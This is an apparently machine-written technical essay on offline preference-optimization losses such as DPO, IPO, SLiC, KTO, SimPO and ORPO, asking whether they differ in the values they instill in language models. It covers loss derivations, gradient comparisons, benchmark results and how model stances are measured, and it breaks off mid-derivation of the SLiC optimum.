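# Do Offline Preference-Optimization Methods Differ in the Values They Instill?

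## Offline preference losses and what it means to instill a value

Offline preference optimization trains a language model on a fixed set of comparisons between responses. For each comparison, someone, usually a human annotator but sometimes another model, has marked the better of two answers to the same prompt. Training makes answers like the marked one more probable and answers like the other one less so. The method is called "offline" because the model generates no new answers during training. Developers use it once a chatbot can already predict text and follow instructions, to make its answers more helpful, less harmful or more pleasant to read.

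Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from 2023, was the first method of this kind to spread widely. SLiC, IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO appeared alongside it or soon after. Each changes the loss, the formula that turns a comparison into a training signal, and their developers have mostly compared them on how good the resulting chatbot is. A separate, harder question is whether the choice of loss also affects what the chatbot favors, such as which side it takes when a user asks about immigration.

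### One comparison, from annotator to gradient

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline that starts with a model trained on example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This SFT model writes two answers to each prompt. For the prompt "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", an example from *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), one answer might argue for open borders while the other hedges. An annotator picks one, and the dataset records the prompt x, the chosen response y_w (w for winner) and the rejected response y_l (l for loser), but not the annotator's reasons. In practice, many teams reuse a public dataset instead. If the model that produced its responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses, so that the starting model resembles the one that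 produced the data.

Training uses two copies of the SFT model. It updates one, the policy π, and keeps the other frozen as the reference policy, π_ref. The probability that the policy generates response y to prompt x is π(y|x). The KL divergence between the two measures how far training has moved the policy from the reference. It is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses generated by the policy. It is zero when both models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that were unlikely under the reference.

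Learning from the annotator's choice takes some assumption about how choices come about. Most of this literature starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose every response has a numerical reward r(x,y). Then

P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A reward gap of 2 gives the higher-reward response an 88% chance, and only an infinite gap makes the choice certain. Because these predictions depend only on gaps, adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of them. Most of the argument below relies on this fact.

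Before DPO, the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons and then used a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO, to train the language model to score well on it. This required keeping several large networks in memory and sampling from the language model throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues used three steps of algebra to eliminate the separate reward model and the sampling.

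They begin from the same objective as RLHF, reward minus a charge for moving away from the reference:

maximize E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The constant β sets the price of departure. This problem has an exact solution, which is the second step:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

π_opt scales each response's reference probability up or down according to its reward. The partition function Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. π_opt is the optimum because the objective can be rewritten as β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when π equals π_opt. However, nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every string the model could write.

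The third step turns the solution around and solves it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β·log[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x).

Bradley-Terry depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so the Z(x) term, which is the same for both, cancels. This leaves the probability of the annotator's choice as a function of two directly computable log-probabilities. DPO maximizes the likelihood of the recorded choices under this formula.

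Some shorthand makes the other losses easier to read. Leave out the prompt, and write s(y) = log π(y) − log π_ref(y) for how much training has raised the log-probability of a response. The margin is h = s(y_w) − s(y_l). On one comparison, then, the loss is

DPO: −log σ(βh).

The implicit reward, β·s(y), is the score a trained model assigns to a response, even if the model was not intended to score responses.

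The gradient update raises log π(y_w) and lowers log π(y_l), both with strength β·σ(−βh). At the start the two copies are identical, so h = 0 and σ(−βh) = 0.5. With β at 0.1, a common setting, σ(−βh) falls to 0.12 when h reaches 20, so the comparison moves the model much less than it did at the start. If h moves the wrong way, to −20, σ(−βh) rises to 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

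The margin h can be the same whether training makes the chosen answer more or less probable. Suppose the reference gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110, and training changes these to −118 and −125. Then h = 2 + 15 = 17, mostly because the rejected answer became less probable. Log-probabilities of −123 and −130 would also give h = 17, and therefore the same DPO loss, even though the chosen answer would be less probable than when training began. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO and IPO both control the ratio between two responses but do not constrain how far each response moves from the reference.

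### What the variants change

IPO comes from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, who wanted to stop DPO from overfitting when annotators are unanimous or merely look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer one answer but the dataset holds only a label or two for that pair, the recorded preference can easily be 100%. Bradley-Terry then calls for an infinite gap, and no value of β holds the model near the reference. IPO swaps the open-ended push for a fixed target (its authors write τ for β):

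IPO: (h − 1/(2β))².

SLiC has two forms. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, wanted something simpler and cheaper than PPO that could also learn from comparisons of other models' outputs. Their loss is max(0, δ − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l)), a hinge that falls to zero once the chosen response leads by δ, plus an SFT term that keeps the model near its starting point. The reference policy does not appear in it. Later work put it in, and Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, use the newer form under the old name:

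SLiC: max(0, 1 − βh).

Written this way, DPO, IPO and SLiC are three curves over the same quantity, which is how Raheja and Pochhi (2026) arrange them in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. While h is small, all three push it up. Once h is large, DPO goes on pushing, ever more weakly; SLiC stops; IPO pulls h back toward its target. (Raheja and Pochhi call the curve Ψ. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use the same letter for a transformation of the preference probabilities, which is a different object, and anyone reading the two side by side is likely to trip over it.)

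KTO drops the pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, wanted to learn from plain thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, which are more plentiful and cheaper than comparisons. They took the shape of the loss from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point:

KTO, desirable response: λ_D·[1 − σ(β(s(y) − z_0))]

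KTO, undesirable response: λ_U·[1 − σ(β(z_0 − s(y)))].

The reference point z_0 is a rough estimate of the KL divergence that takes little compute, because the algorithm gets it by matching prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch. The two λ's set the weights of good and bad examples. KTO does not use h. It moves each response separately relative to z_0, so it is a pointwise loss, while DPO, IPO and SLiC are pairwise. This distinction matters to the argument that the losses differ only in how they optimize. The KTO curve is also flat at both ends, so an example with an extremely high or low implicit reward contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

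With SimPO, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, set out to fix a mismatch. DPO trains a ratio to the reference policy, but no reference policy is present when the finished model writes, and what guides the writing is roughly the average log-probability per token. After DPO training, they found, the chosen response was ahead on that average in only about half of the training comparisons. SimPO trains the average itself:

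SimPO: −log σ(β·log π(y_w)/|y_w| − β·log π(y_l)/|y_l| − γ).

Here |y| is the length in tokens and γ is the margin by which the chosen response must outscore the rejected one. Because the loss has no reference policy, it also has no KL penalty. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the model from drifting, and they report that the KL divergence stays low.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, wanted to fold SFT and preference training into one stage and do without a reference model. They had noticed that when they fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on chosen responses only, the probability of the rejected responses rose too. Their loss is the ordinary SFT term with a penalty attached:

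ORPO: −log p(y_w) − λ·log σ(log[p(y_w)/(1 − p(y_w))] − log[p(y_l)/(1 − p(y_l))]),

with p(y) = exp(log π(y)/|y|), the typical probability per token.

Researchers proposed the losses in this group to reduce cost, improve stability, use cheaper labels or limit overfitting. None of them proposed a loss to give a model different opinions. Ethayarajh and colleagues come closest, since they argue that losses of this family carry assumptions about human utility and that no single one is best for every setting.

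### Three ways two losses can differ

Two teams could start from the same SFT model and the same comparisons, train with different losses, and end up with chatbots that behave differently. The difference could have three explanations, each calling for a different reaction.

The losses may have the same optimum but approach it by different paths. RLHF and DPO are the standard example. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two have the same population optimum, which is the policy each would reach with unlimited data and a model able to represent any distribution. This holds even if Bradley-Terry describes the annotators poorly, as long as a best-fitting finite reward exists. Finished models can still differ, because real runs stop after one to three epochs at a chosen learning rate. Such differences come from optimization and go away with enough data, training and tuning.

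The losses can also have different optima on the same data. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses 50% each and annotators always prefer the first. DPO's optimum gives the first response 100% at every value of β. IPO's gives it σ(1/(2β)), which is 62% when β is 1 and 99% when β is 0.1. Training longer or using a bigger network will not close that gap, although changing β might. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes IPO's optimum as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference policy and the distribution from which the compared responses came. Changing how the responses are sampled can therefore move the optimum even when the loss stays the same, so "the same data" has to include the same sampling distribution.

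The remaining possibility is that both losses fit the comparisons equally well, but the resulting models differ on everything the comparisons did not cover. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example in an appendix with three responses, of which annotators only ever see the first two. The loss fixes only the ratio between those two. If that ratio is 2 to 1, a policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% minimizes the loss, and so does one that gives them 2%, 1% and 97%. The comparisons leave almost all of a language model's behavior undetermined in this way, because a typical dataset includes only two of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt and omits most of the prompts that users will type. The model's behavior in those cases depends on the starting model, how the network generalizes, and the size and order of the updates, which the loss partly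 determines.

Two losses differ in the values they instill if they have different targets or generalize differently, but not if they only take different paths to the same target. This distinction is less clear in practice, because two paths that agree on the training prompts can lead to solutions that disagree elsewhere. A workable test is to tune each loss properly, bring the models to a similar fit or a similar KL divergence from the reference model, and then ask them questions from outside the training data. If an experiment finds a difference between two losses at their default settings, we can't tell from that result which kind of difference it is.

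### Measuring what a model values

Any such test needs a measure of values, and the available ones are all partial. In the most explicit definition, from Bhatia and colleagues, a value is the hidden position behind a model's answers to questions that call for judgment as well as facts, such as "should we stop immigration?" rather than "what is the current immigration rate?" Since they can't observe that position directly, they measure whether each answer's stance is support, neutral or oppose.

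They start with PRISM, a dataset of 8,100 prompts from annotators in 75 countries. They turn the prompts into questions, sort them into 11 topics and keep 50 per topic, 550 in all. The model under study answers each question five times, in at most 256 tokens. GPT-4o then assigns each answer a probability for each of the three stances, and the average of these probabilities over a topic is the model's stance distribution for that topic. Two authors checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

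This measure is good at detecting when a model changes sides, but much less sensitive to subtler differences. Two models can both oppose an immigration ban, one out of concern for refugees and the other out of concern for employers, and get identical scores, though their reasons would lead them to disagree on other questions. "Neutral" covers a refusal, a careful weighing of both sides and a bland non-answer. Averaging also hides differences, since a topic score of half support and half oppose could come from a model that picks a side at random each time or from one with firm and opposite views on two kinds of question. A hand check of 100 cases leaves plenty of room for error when the shift under study is a few percentage points.

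A second approach infers a ranking of the model's values from its answers to questionnaires or dilemmas. Bhatia and colleagues list several frameworks that others have borrowed to probe models' values, among them Moral Foundations and the Schwartz theory of basic values, a psychological scheme with entries such as security, benevolence and achievement. A ranking can capture trade-offs that a stance on one topic misses. But it doesn't measure how strongly the model holds each value, so a strong commitment and a slight tilt look the same. It can also include only the values that the chosen framework lists. Forced choices produce a ranking even from a model that answers at random, so a ranking means little until someone has reworded the questions and obtained the same order. A model's answers to a questionnaire also don't guarantee anything about what it will write when a user asks for help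 with a letter.

The third measure computes the implicit reward, β·s(y), for each of two responses that the model did not train on and checks which scores higher. This takes little compute, needs no judge and directly tests generalization, which Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) put first among the research questions in *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. Its weakness is that a model can give a response the higher score and still be less likely to write it. A theorem by Ethayarajh and colleagues shows how large this gap can be. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, while the reference policy gives A a probability of 20% and B 80%. With β at 1, the optimal DPO policy has a higher implicit reward for A, the majority's choice, but it writes B 73% of the time because the reference favored B more strongly than the annotators favored A. A small enough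 β would make the policy favor A in this case, but with a more lopsided reference it would favor B again.

IPO has the same property. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's target is the reference model's log-ratio plus a constant, so a model can reach zero loss while the rejected response remains more probable. The losses are also hard to compare on a single score, because SimPO and ORPO train without a reference policy and so optimize a different quantity from β·s(y). Any score an experimenter picks will suit some losses better than others.

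Most papers that introduce a variant use none of these measures. They report a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a strong model prefers the new model's answer to a baseline's. Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with many losses and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 general instructions. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge and a correction for length, SimPO reached 21.5% and DPO 15.1%. These win rates don't measure the views a model expresses on a topic such as immigration, so two models with opposite views could both score 21.5% if they wrote equally well.

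The prompts and the judging criteria are both part of the reason. Arena-Hard, another benchmark in the same comparison, has 500 technical problem-solving queries, which give a model little reason to take a side. Ethayarajh and colleagues had GPT-4 judge helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, and an answer can do well on all three whichever side of a political argument it takes. If the judge does favor one side, the score partly reflects values, but their effect can't be separated from that of everything else the judge rewards from the score alone.

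Length is the most familiar part of that mixture. In the summarization experiments of Zhao and colleagues, a ranking model preferred the SFT model's summaries to human-written ones 45% of the time. After SLiC training directly on the human comparisons, the figure rose to 83% and the average summary grew from 24 words to 41. Zhao and colleagues needed a separate human study to show that the improvement was more than padding. In that study, raters still favored another version of the method when comparing summaries of similar length.

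## The view that the losses differ only in how they optimize

A developer who accepts this view expects that switching from DPO to IPO, then retuning β and the learning rate, will produce much the same chatbot with much the same opinions. Support for the view comes from both the algebra of the losses and experiments that tune many losses on the same data. The algebra bears more directly on values than the experiments do, but it covers fewer losses.

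### One curve over the margin

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat each comparison as a classification problem: given two responses, predict which one the annotator chose. Statisticians already had a stock of convex curves for training classifiers. Each curve f becomes an offline preference loss, f(βh), once βh takes the place of the classifier's output. Writing z for βh, three of the curves give familiar losses:

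DPO: f(z) = log(1 + e^(−z))

SLiC: f(z) = max(0, 1 − z)

IPO: f(z) = (z − 1)².

(In this notation, β for IPO is twice the β in IPO's original formula.) Other classifier curves, such as the exponential loss behind the AdaBoost algorithm, give preference losses that nobody had yet proposed.

The gradient of f(βh) is β·f′(βh)·∇h. Because the reference policy is frozen, ∇h is ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l), which is the same for every loss in the family. Only the multiplier f′(βh) depends on the loss. At the start of training, h is zero for every comparison, and f′(0) is −1/2 for DPO, −1 for SLiC and −2 for IPO. At the same β, the three gradients therefore point in the same direction, with lengths in the ratio 1:2:4. The difference in length hardly matters with Adam, the usual optimizer, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient.

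This is stronger agreement than a similar win rate. The gradient covers every parameter in the network, so if the first updates have the same length, the three losses produce the same model, with the same answers about immigration.

As training moves h away from zero, the multipliers start to differ. While βh is still small, Tang and colleagues approximate the loss by its second-order expansion:

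E[f(βh)] ≈ f(0) + f′(0)·β·E[h] + ½·f″(0)·β²·E[h²].

The averages run over the comparisons in the dataset. Since f′(0) is negative, the middle term lowers the loss when margins grow. The last term raises it when margins move away from zero in either direction, which keeps the policy near the reference. Completing the square turns the expression, up to constants, into (β′h − 1)². That is IPO with a rescaled β:

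β′ = β·f″(0)/|f′(0)|.

For DPO, f″(0) is 1/4, so β′ is β/2. To second order, DPO is IPO with half the β.

DPO and IPO with the halved β have similar multipliers when DPO's βh is close to zero. At βh = 0.5, DPO's multiplier has fallen to 76% of its starting size and IPO's to 75%. At βh = −0.5, where the model has got the comparison wrong, the multipliers are 124% and 125% of their starting size. The two methods differ more when βh is large. At βh = 4, DPO still widens the margin, with under 4% of its original strength, whereas IPO narrows it as strongly as it first widened it.

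SLiC matches less well because its curve is a straight line around zero, so f″(0) is zero and the expansion has no term that keeps the policy close to the reference policy. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion does not work for a curve with a kink, such as SLiC's.

Tang and colleagues also compared the losses in a setting where they controlled the true preferences. They used an 11-billion-parameter model to relabel a dataset of summary comparisons and treated its judgments as the standard of quality. They then trained much smaller models on the relabeled data with six different curves and a range of β values. For every curve, quality first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and it peaked at a similar height and KL divergence. The β that produced the peak was about 1 for IPO's squared curve and about 10 for most of the others. The expansion predicts a factor of only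 2 between DPO and IPO, so the shape of the curves far from zero presumably accounts for some of the gap. When they trained on the original human labels and used PaLM 2 as the judge, the losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of curve.

A classical theorem applies when f is convex and differentiable with f′(0) < 0 and the model can assign any score to any pair of responses. A model that fully minimizes the loss then sides with the majority of annotators on every pair. If 70% of them prefer the hedged answer about immigration, DPO and IPO both favor it. Tang and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that some of this carries over to models that give each response its own score. They add that the sizes of the predictions can still differ drastically between losses, which is why DPO and IPO have different population optima.

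SimPO and ORPO fall outside the argument because neither is a function of h. SimPO has no reference policy, so the chosen and rejected scores already differ when training begins, and the first update gives more weight to comparisons that the SFT model ranks wrongly. That update also has a different direction, because SimPO divides each response's gradient by the response's length. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, SimPO puts twice as much weight on lowering the rejected answer's log-probability as on raising the chosen answer's, while DPO weights the two equally.

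ORPO also works per token, and it multiplies each response's gradient by 1/(1 − p), where p is the typical probability of a token in that response. This factor is 2 when p = 0.5 and 1.25 when p = 0.2. In its original form, ORPO also has an SFT term, which raises the chosen response's probability regardless of the rejected one. No rescaling of β turns either gradient into DPO's, so only experiments can support the view for these two losses.

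### Eight losses under one protocol

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough of these experiments. It compares four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four pointwise ones (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). ASFT, for example, uses the same log-odds score as ORPO, but has separate terms for the chosen and rejected responses. The comparison does not include KTO or SLiC.

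ORPO and ASFT normally train a base model in one stage, with an SFT term inside the loss and no β. To compare them with the other methods, Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the SFT term into a separate first stage and multiplied the log-odds by a β. On Llama 3.1 8B, the separate SFT stage raised ORPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. In the main experiments, tuning β added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. A comparison of the published recipes would therefore have made ORPO look much worse than DPO, even though most of the difference came from training in one stage instead of two.

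In the main experiments on general instructions, Gorbatovski and colleagues first trained every model with SFT on about 208,000 UltraChat conversations, then on about 61,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. For each loss, they tried at least six values of β and, with a few exceptions, three or four learning rates between 3×10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. For two narrower tasks, they trained Llama 3B to summarize Reddit posts (TL;DR) and Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B to solve math problems. All the experiments together took about 651 GPU-days. The table gives each loss's result at its best settings.

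| Loss | Type | Best β, Llama 8B | TL;DR wins, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Math, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 0.003 | 91.2% | 11.4% | 26.8% | 32.8% |
| IPO | pairwise | 0.001 | 91.4% | 11.2% | 28.2% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 1.0 | 91.6% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 0.5 | 90.2% | 10.7% | 28.3% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 0.003 | 92.6% | 10.4% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
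| NCA | pointwise | 0.0003 | 91.8% | 10.3% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 0.0003 | 91.4% | 10.6% | 23.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 0.1 | 87.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 30.8% |

On TL;DR, GPT-4o compared each model's summaries of 500 posts with reference summaries. The SFT model won 35.6% of the time, and the preference-trained models won between 87.2% and 92.6%. The standard error is a little over one point, so the losses other than ASFT are hard to distinguish. The same is true of Llama 3B on general instructions.

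At 8B the losses split into two groups. The pairwise losses all score within a point and a half of each other, and the best pointwise loss scores more than three points below the worst pairwise one. The same split appears on Arena-Hard, where the pairwise losses score 19.0% to 21.5% and the pointwise ones 13.5% to 17.3%, and on both benchmarks with Mistral 7B. The math results are averaged over six sets of problems with checkable answers, so they don't depend on a judge. In those results, the two groups overlap for the 7B version of Qwen 2.5 and separate for the 14B version.

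Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to check the split between pairwise and pointwise losses. Eight losses can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways. At 8B, the division into pairwise and pointwise gave the largest difference in average score on all four of their quality measures, so each p-value was 1/70, or 0.014. This is the lowest p-value the test can give with eight losses. It means that every pairwise loss outscored every pointwise one, but it does not measure the size of the gap. The four measures also score the same eight models, so they are not independent confirmations. At 3B the p-values ranged from 0.014 to 0.443.

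Better evidence that the grouping matters comes from pairs of losses that share a score and differ only in how they use it. ORPO and ASFT, one such pair, differ by more than seven points at 8B. Gorbatovski and colleagues built two more pairs from the scores used in AlphaPO and in a forward-KL version of DPO. On math at 14B, the pairwise form scored higher in both pairs, 31.6% to 29.2% and 28.4% to 27.5%. The choice between log-odds and a ratio to the reference policy had no consistent effect.

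The tuned settings also provide a rough check on Tang and colleagues' expansion. With each loss in its original form, DPO at a given β should behave like IPO at a quarter of that β, so the best β for DPO should be about 4 times IPO's. It was 3 times IPO's on Llama 8B, 5 times on Mistral, 10 times in both Llama 3B experiments, and 2 and 10 times on the math tasks. These ratios are all within a factor of 2.5 of the expected value, on grids where neighboring values often differ by a factor of 5.

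The equal-gradient argument is weaker, because it also applies to losses that produce different results. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO measure both responses against the reference policy, so their scores start at zero. At that point, the gradient of each loss puts equal and opposite weights on the chosen and rejected responses, as DPO's does. Yet at 8B these three losses finish about four and a half points below the pairwise average, so starting in the same direction evidently doesn't guarantee the same result. NCA and Cal-DPO already differ from DPO at second order, where they penalize the movement of each response as well as, or instead of, the gap between them.

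Gorbatovski and colleagues tested how much the SFT stage contributes by repeating it with between 1% and 100% of UltraChat and then applying each loss at its best settings. With 5% to 10% of the data, models trained with any of the losses reached at least 95% of their full-data score. With less than 5%, DPO and IPO did best, and with more than 5%, the pairwise losses generally beat the pointwise ones. The reference policy may help when the SFT model is weak, but it is no longer an advantage once the model has been trained on about 10,000 to 20,000 conversations.

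Other comparisons with less tuning have had similar results. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school math problems, five times with each of 20 losses. None did statistically significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO did significantly worse, by 11.5 points. At 7B, SimPO had the highest score, 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO. But Li used each loss's default settings, and some of SimPO's lead at 7B came from putting answers in the expected format.

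The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the losses perform equally. ORPO averaged four points more than DPO, yet the difference was not significant in the corrected test, so five runs per loss could easily miss a real difference of a few points. On general benchmarks outside math, the trained 1.5B models scored within half a point of each other. This is weak evidence for the view, because training moved none of them more than 0.3 points from the untrained model's score.

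In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) placed both DPO and IPO in the top group after more than 3,500 runs. But their version of DPO used new preferences collected during training, so the result is only indirect evidence about offline losses.

Comparing losses at their default settings is a serious weakness in this kind of work, because the result may reflect little more than which loss's defaults happened to suit the task. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that DPO's results depend strongly on β and the learning rate, and that the settings with the lowest validation loss often don't score best on benchmarks. Mahadik concludes that developers have to tune for the particular model, dataset and evaluation.

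### The average score of a prompt

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the difference between pairwise and pointwise losses by the average score a model gives to the responses to one prompt. Suppose the chosen response has a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. Subtracting 2 from both leaves the gap between them unchanged, so a pairwise loss stays the same. The pointwise loss of ASFT falls, because its term for the rejected response improves by more than its term for the chosen response worsens. ASFT tends to shift both scores together unless σ(r_w) + σ(r_l) = 1, where r_w and r_l are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, as with scores of 1 and −1.

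A pointwise loss thus trains the model both to rank the responses and to move the average score for each prompt to a particular level. The hypothesis is that adjusting the level takes up capacity the network could have used for comparisons it still gets wrong. Pairwise losses should therefore perform better only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, since the network has enough capacity for both goals on an easy task, and a small model can do little about either on a very hard one.

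Gorbatovski and colleagues built a toy task to test this. Each prompt was a number between 0 and 1 with two responses of random quality, and a tiny network learned to score the responses. When the average quality was the same for every prompt, all the losses did equally well. The researchers then added 0.9 to the quality of both responses for every prompt below 0.5. This did not change which response was better. The pointwise losses removed more of the added difference between prompts than the pairwise losses did. They also ranked responses less accurately when the network had about three hidden units, but caught up when it had more than four.

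Results from real models partly support the hypothesis. At 8B, prompts differed more in their average score after pairwise training, as the hypothesis predicts, but the results at 3B were mixed. However, "intermediate difficulty" has no independent measure. If two losses tie, the task can be called too easy or too hard, and if they differ, it can be called intermediate. A convincing test would establish a task's difficulty before comparing the losses on it.

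Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the losses "differ in how they handle dataset-induced biases", and they leave open whether removing such biases is good. By "bias" they mean the average score for a prompt, not prejudice. Even so, they are conceding a difference in what the model learns, not just how fast it learns.

Changing the average score of the two training responses doesn't change their ranking, but it may change the rest of the model's behavior. Suppose the two training answers to the immigration question are one that supports open borders and one that hedges. If training raises the probability of both, and of the many answers that resemble them, it must lower the probability of everything else, such as a refusal or an argument for closing the border. Pairwise losses don't directly control the combined probability of the two training answers, whereas a pointwise loss has a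 target level for it, so two models trained with these different losses could agree on every comparison in the dataset and still differ in how often they refuse to answer.

Limited capacity could also affect which values a model learns. A comparison between two equally fluent answers that differ only in stance is probably harder to learn than one between a clear answer and a muddled one. If pointwise losses leave more of the hard comparisons unlearned, models trained with them would learn less of what annotators think about, say, immigration and proportionally more of their taste in prose. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured quality, KL divergence and average scores, so their results don't show whether this happens.

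The view that the losses differ only in how they optimize is plausible for pairwise losses after careful tuning, but switching from a pairwise to a pointwise loss seems to change more than the optimization.

### Equal win rates, different values

Even for the pairwise losses, most of the experimental evidence consists of win rates, which can be equal for models with opposite opinions. How much this matters depends on what the judges respond to. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied the judge in Arena-Hard, one of the benchmarks that Gorbatovski and colleagues used. They asked four judge models to grade answers overall and on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. The average correlation with the overall grade was 0.999 for style, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

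Then they altered the best-scoring model's answers. Rewriting them in a sarcastic tone, with the facts intact, lowered the score by 96%. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered it by only 13%. They did not try reversing a political stance, but a judge that penalizes a false statement so little could easily overlook a changed opinion. The math benchmarks avoid this problem, but they contain no questions whose answers could reveal a model's values.

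In one case, models with similar win rates differed slightly in another way. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), which introduces a loss called MMPO, reports win rates on Llama 3 8B of 63.4% for MMPO and 64.5% for DPO at its best setting. At that setting, DPO scored 1.5% lower than MMPO on tests of general ability. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced MMPO and concerns ability, but similar win rates could hide a gap in values in the same way. Tuning makes that more likely. Gorbatovski and colleagues chose the settings for each loss by its benchmark scores, which makes the models' scores on those benchmarks more similar but not necessarily their behavior elsewhere.

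Defenders of the view have a theoretical reply in *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), which sets two requirements for any measure of a model trained on preferences. For one prompt with one possible answer and one opposing answer, the measure must rise with the probability that annotators prefer the model's answer. Across many prompts and answers, it must weight each case by how often it occurs. The paper proves that only forms of win rate meet both requirements. On this reasoning, if annotators care about a model's stance on immigration, their choices and therefore the win rate will reflect it, and otherwise the preference data contain no grounds for calling one stance better.

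The theorem is sound. It identifies the right way to grade a model's quality by its annotators' preferences, but two very different models can earn the same grade. If half the annotators favor open borders and half oppose them, a model that always argues for open borders and one that always argues against them can have equal win rates, though a user would notice the difference at once. The theorem also concerns the preferences of the people who supplied the data, but AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a language model's preferences instead.

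Zhang and Ranganath also report that optimization success predicts a model's performance better than the choice of objective does. This is at most indirect support for the view, because that experiment compared objectives that optimize win rate directly, using samples from the model, and DPO and its variants do not.

The better defense rests on the gradients, which determine everything a model learns, not just what a judge rewards. As long as βh stays small, DPO and IPO with matched β give nearly the same updates to every parameter, so they should produce nearly the same opinions. Tuned values of β can be low enough to keep βh small. At DPO's best setting on Llama 8B, β = 0.003, βh does not reach 0.5 until the margin h is about 167. The margin is a sum over all the tokens in two responses, so long answers could reach that figure, but short ones are unlikely to. This is a reason, independent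 of win rates, to expect DPO and IPO to instill similar values. There is no such argument for SimPO and ORPO. Showing whether they share DPO's values as well as its scores requires a direct measurement of the models' stances, like the one that Bhatia and colleagues developed.

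## The view that the losses aim at different targets

DPO and IPO make nearly the same updates only while βh is small. The variants were designed with less attention to these early updates than to where training would settle under each loss if it ran to completion. Those end points differ, and the size of the difference depends on how divided the annotators are.

### A contested question and a settled one

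Suppose a prompt has only two answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. A share p of annotators prefers A. On the immigration question, p might be 0.6. On whether a doctor may lie to a patient about a diagnosis, p might be 0.9 if A is the answer that says no.

Let h be the margin of A over B. The starting model gives A and B equal probability, and they are the only possible answers, so h equals log[π(A)/π(B)] and the trained model produces A with probability σ(h). The margin of the chosen response over the rejected one is h in the share p of comparisons where A is chosen, and −h in the rest. The population optimum is the h that minimizes the average loss over all comparisons.

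For DPO, that average is −p·log σ(βh) − (1 − p)·log σ(−βh). Its derivative is β[σ(βh) − p], which is zero when σ(βh) = p. The optimal margin is therefore

DPO: h = log[p/(1 − p)]/β.

For IPO, writing τ for its β as its designers do, the average is p(h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p)(h + 1/(2τ))². A weighted sum of squares has its minimum at the weighted average of the two targets:

IPO: h = (2p − 1)/(2τ).

For the hinge loss in SLiC, the average is a chain of straight lines. Between −1/β and 1/β its slope is β(1 − 2p), which is negative when A has the majority. Beyond 1/β the slope is β(1 − p), which is positive. The minimum is at the corner, for any p strictly between 0.5 and 1:

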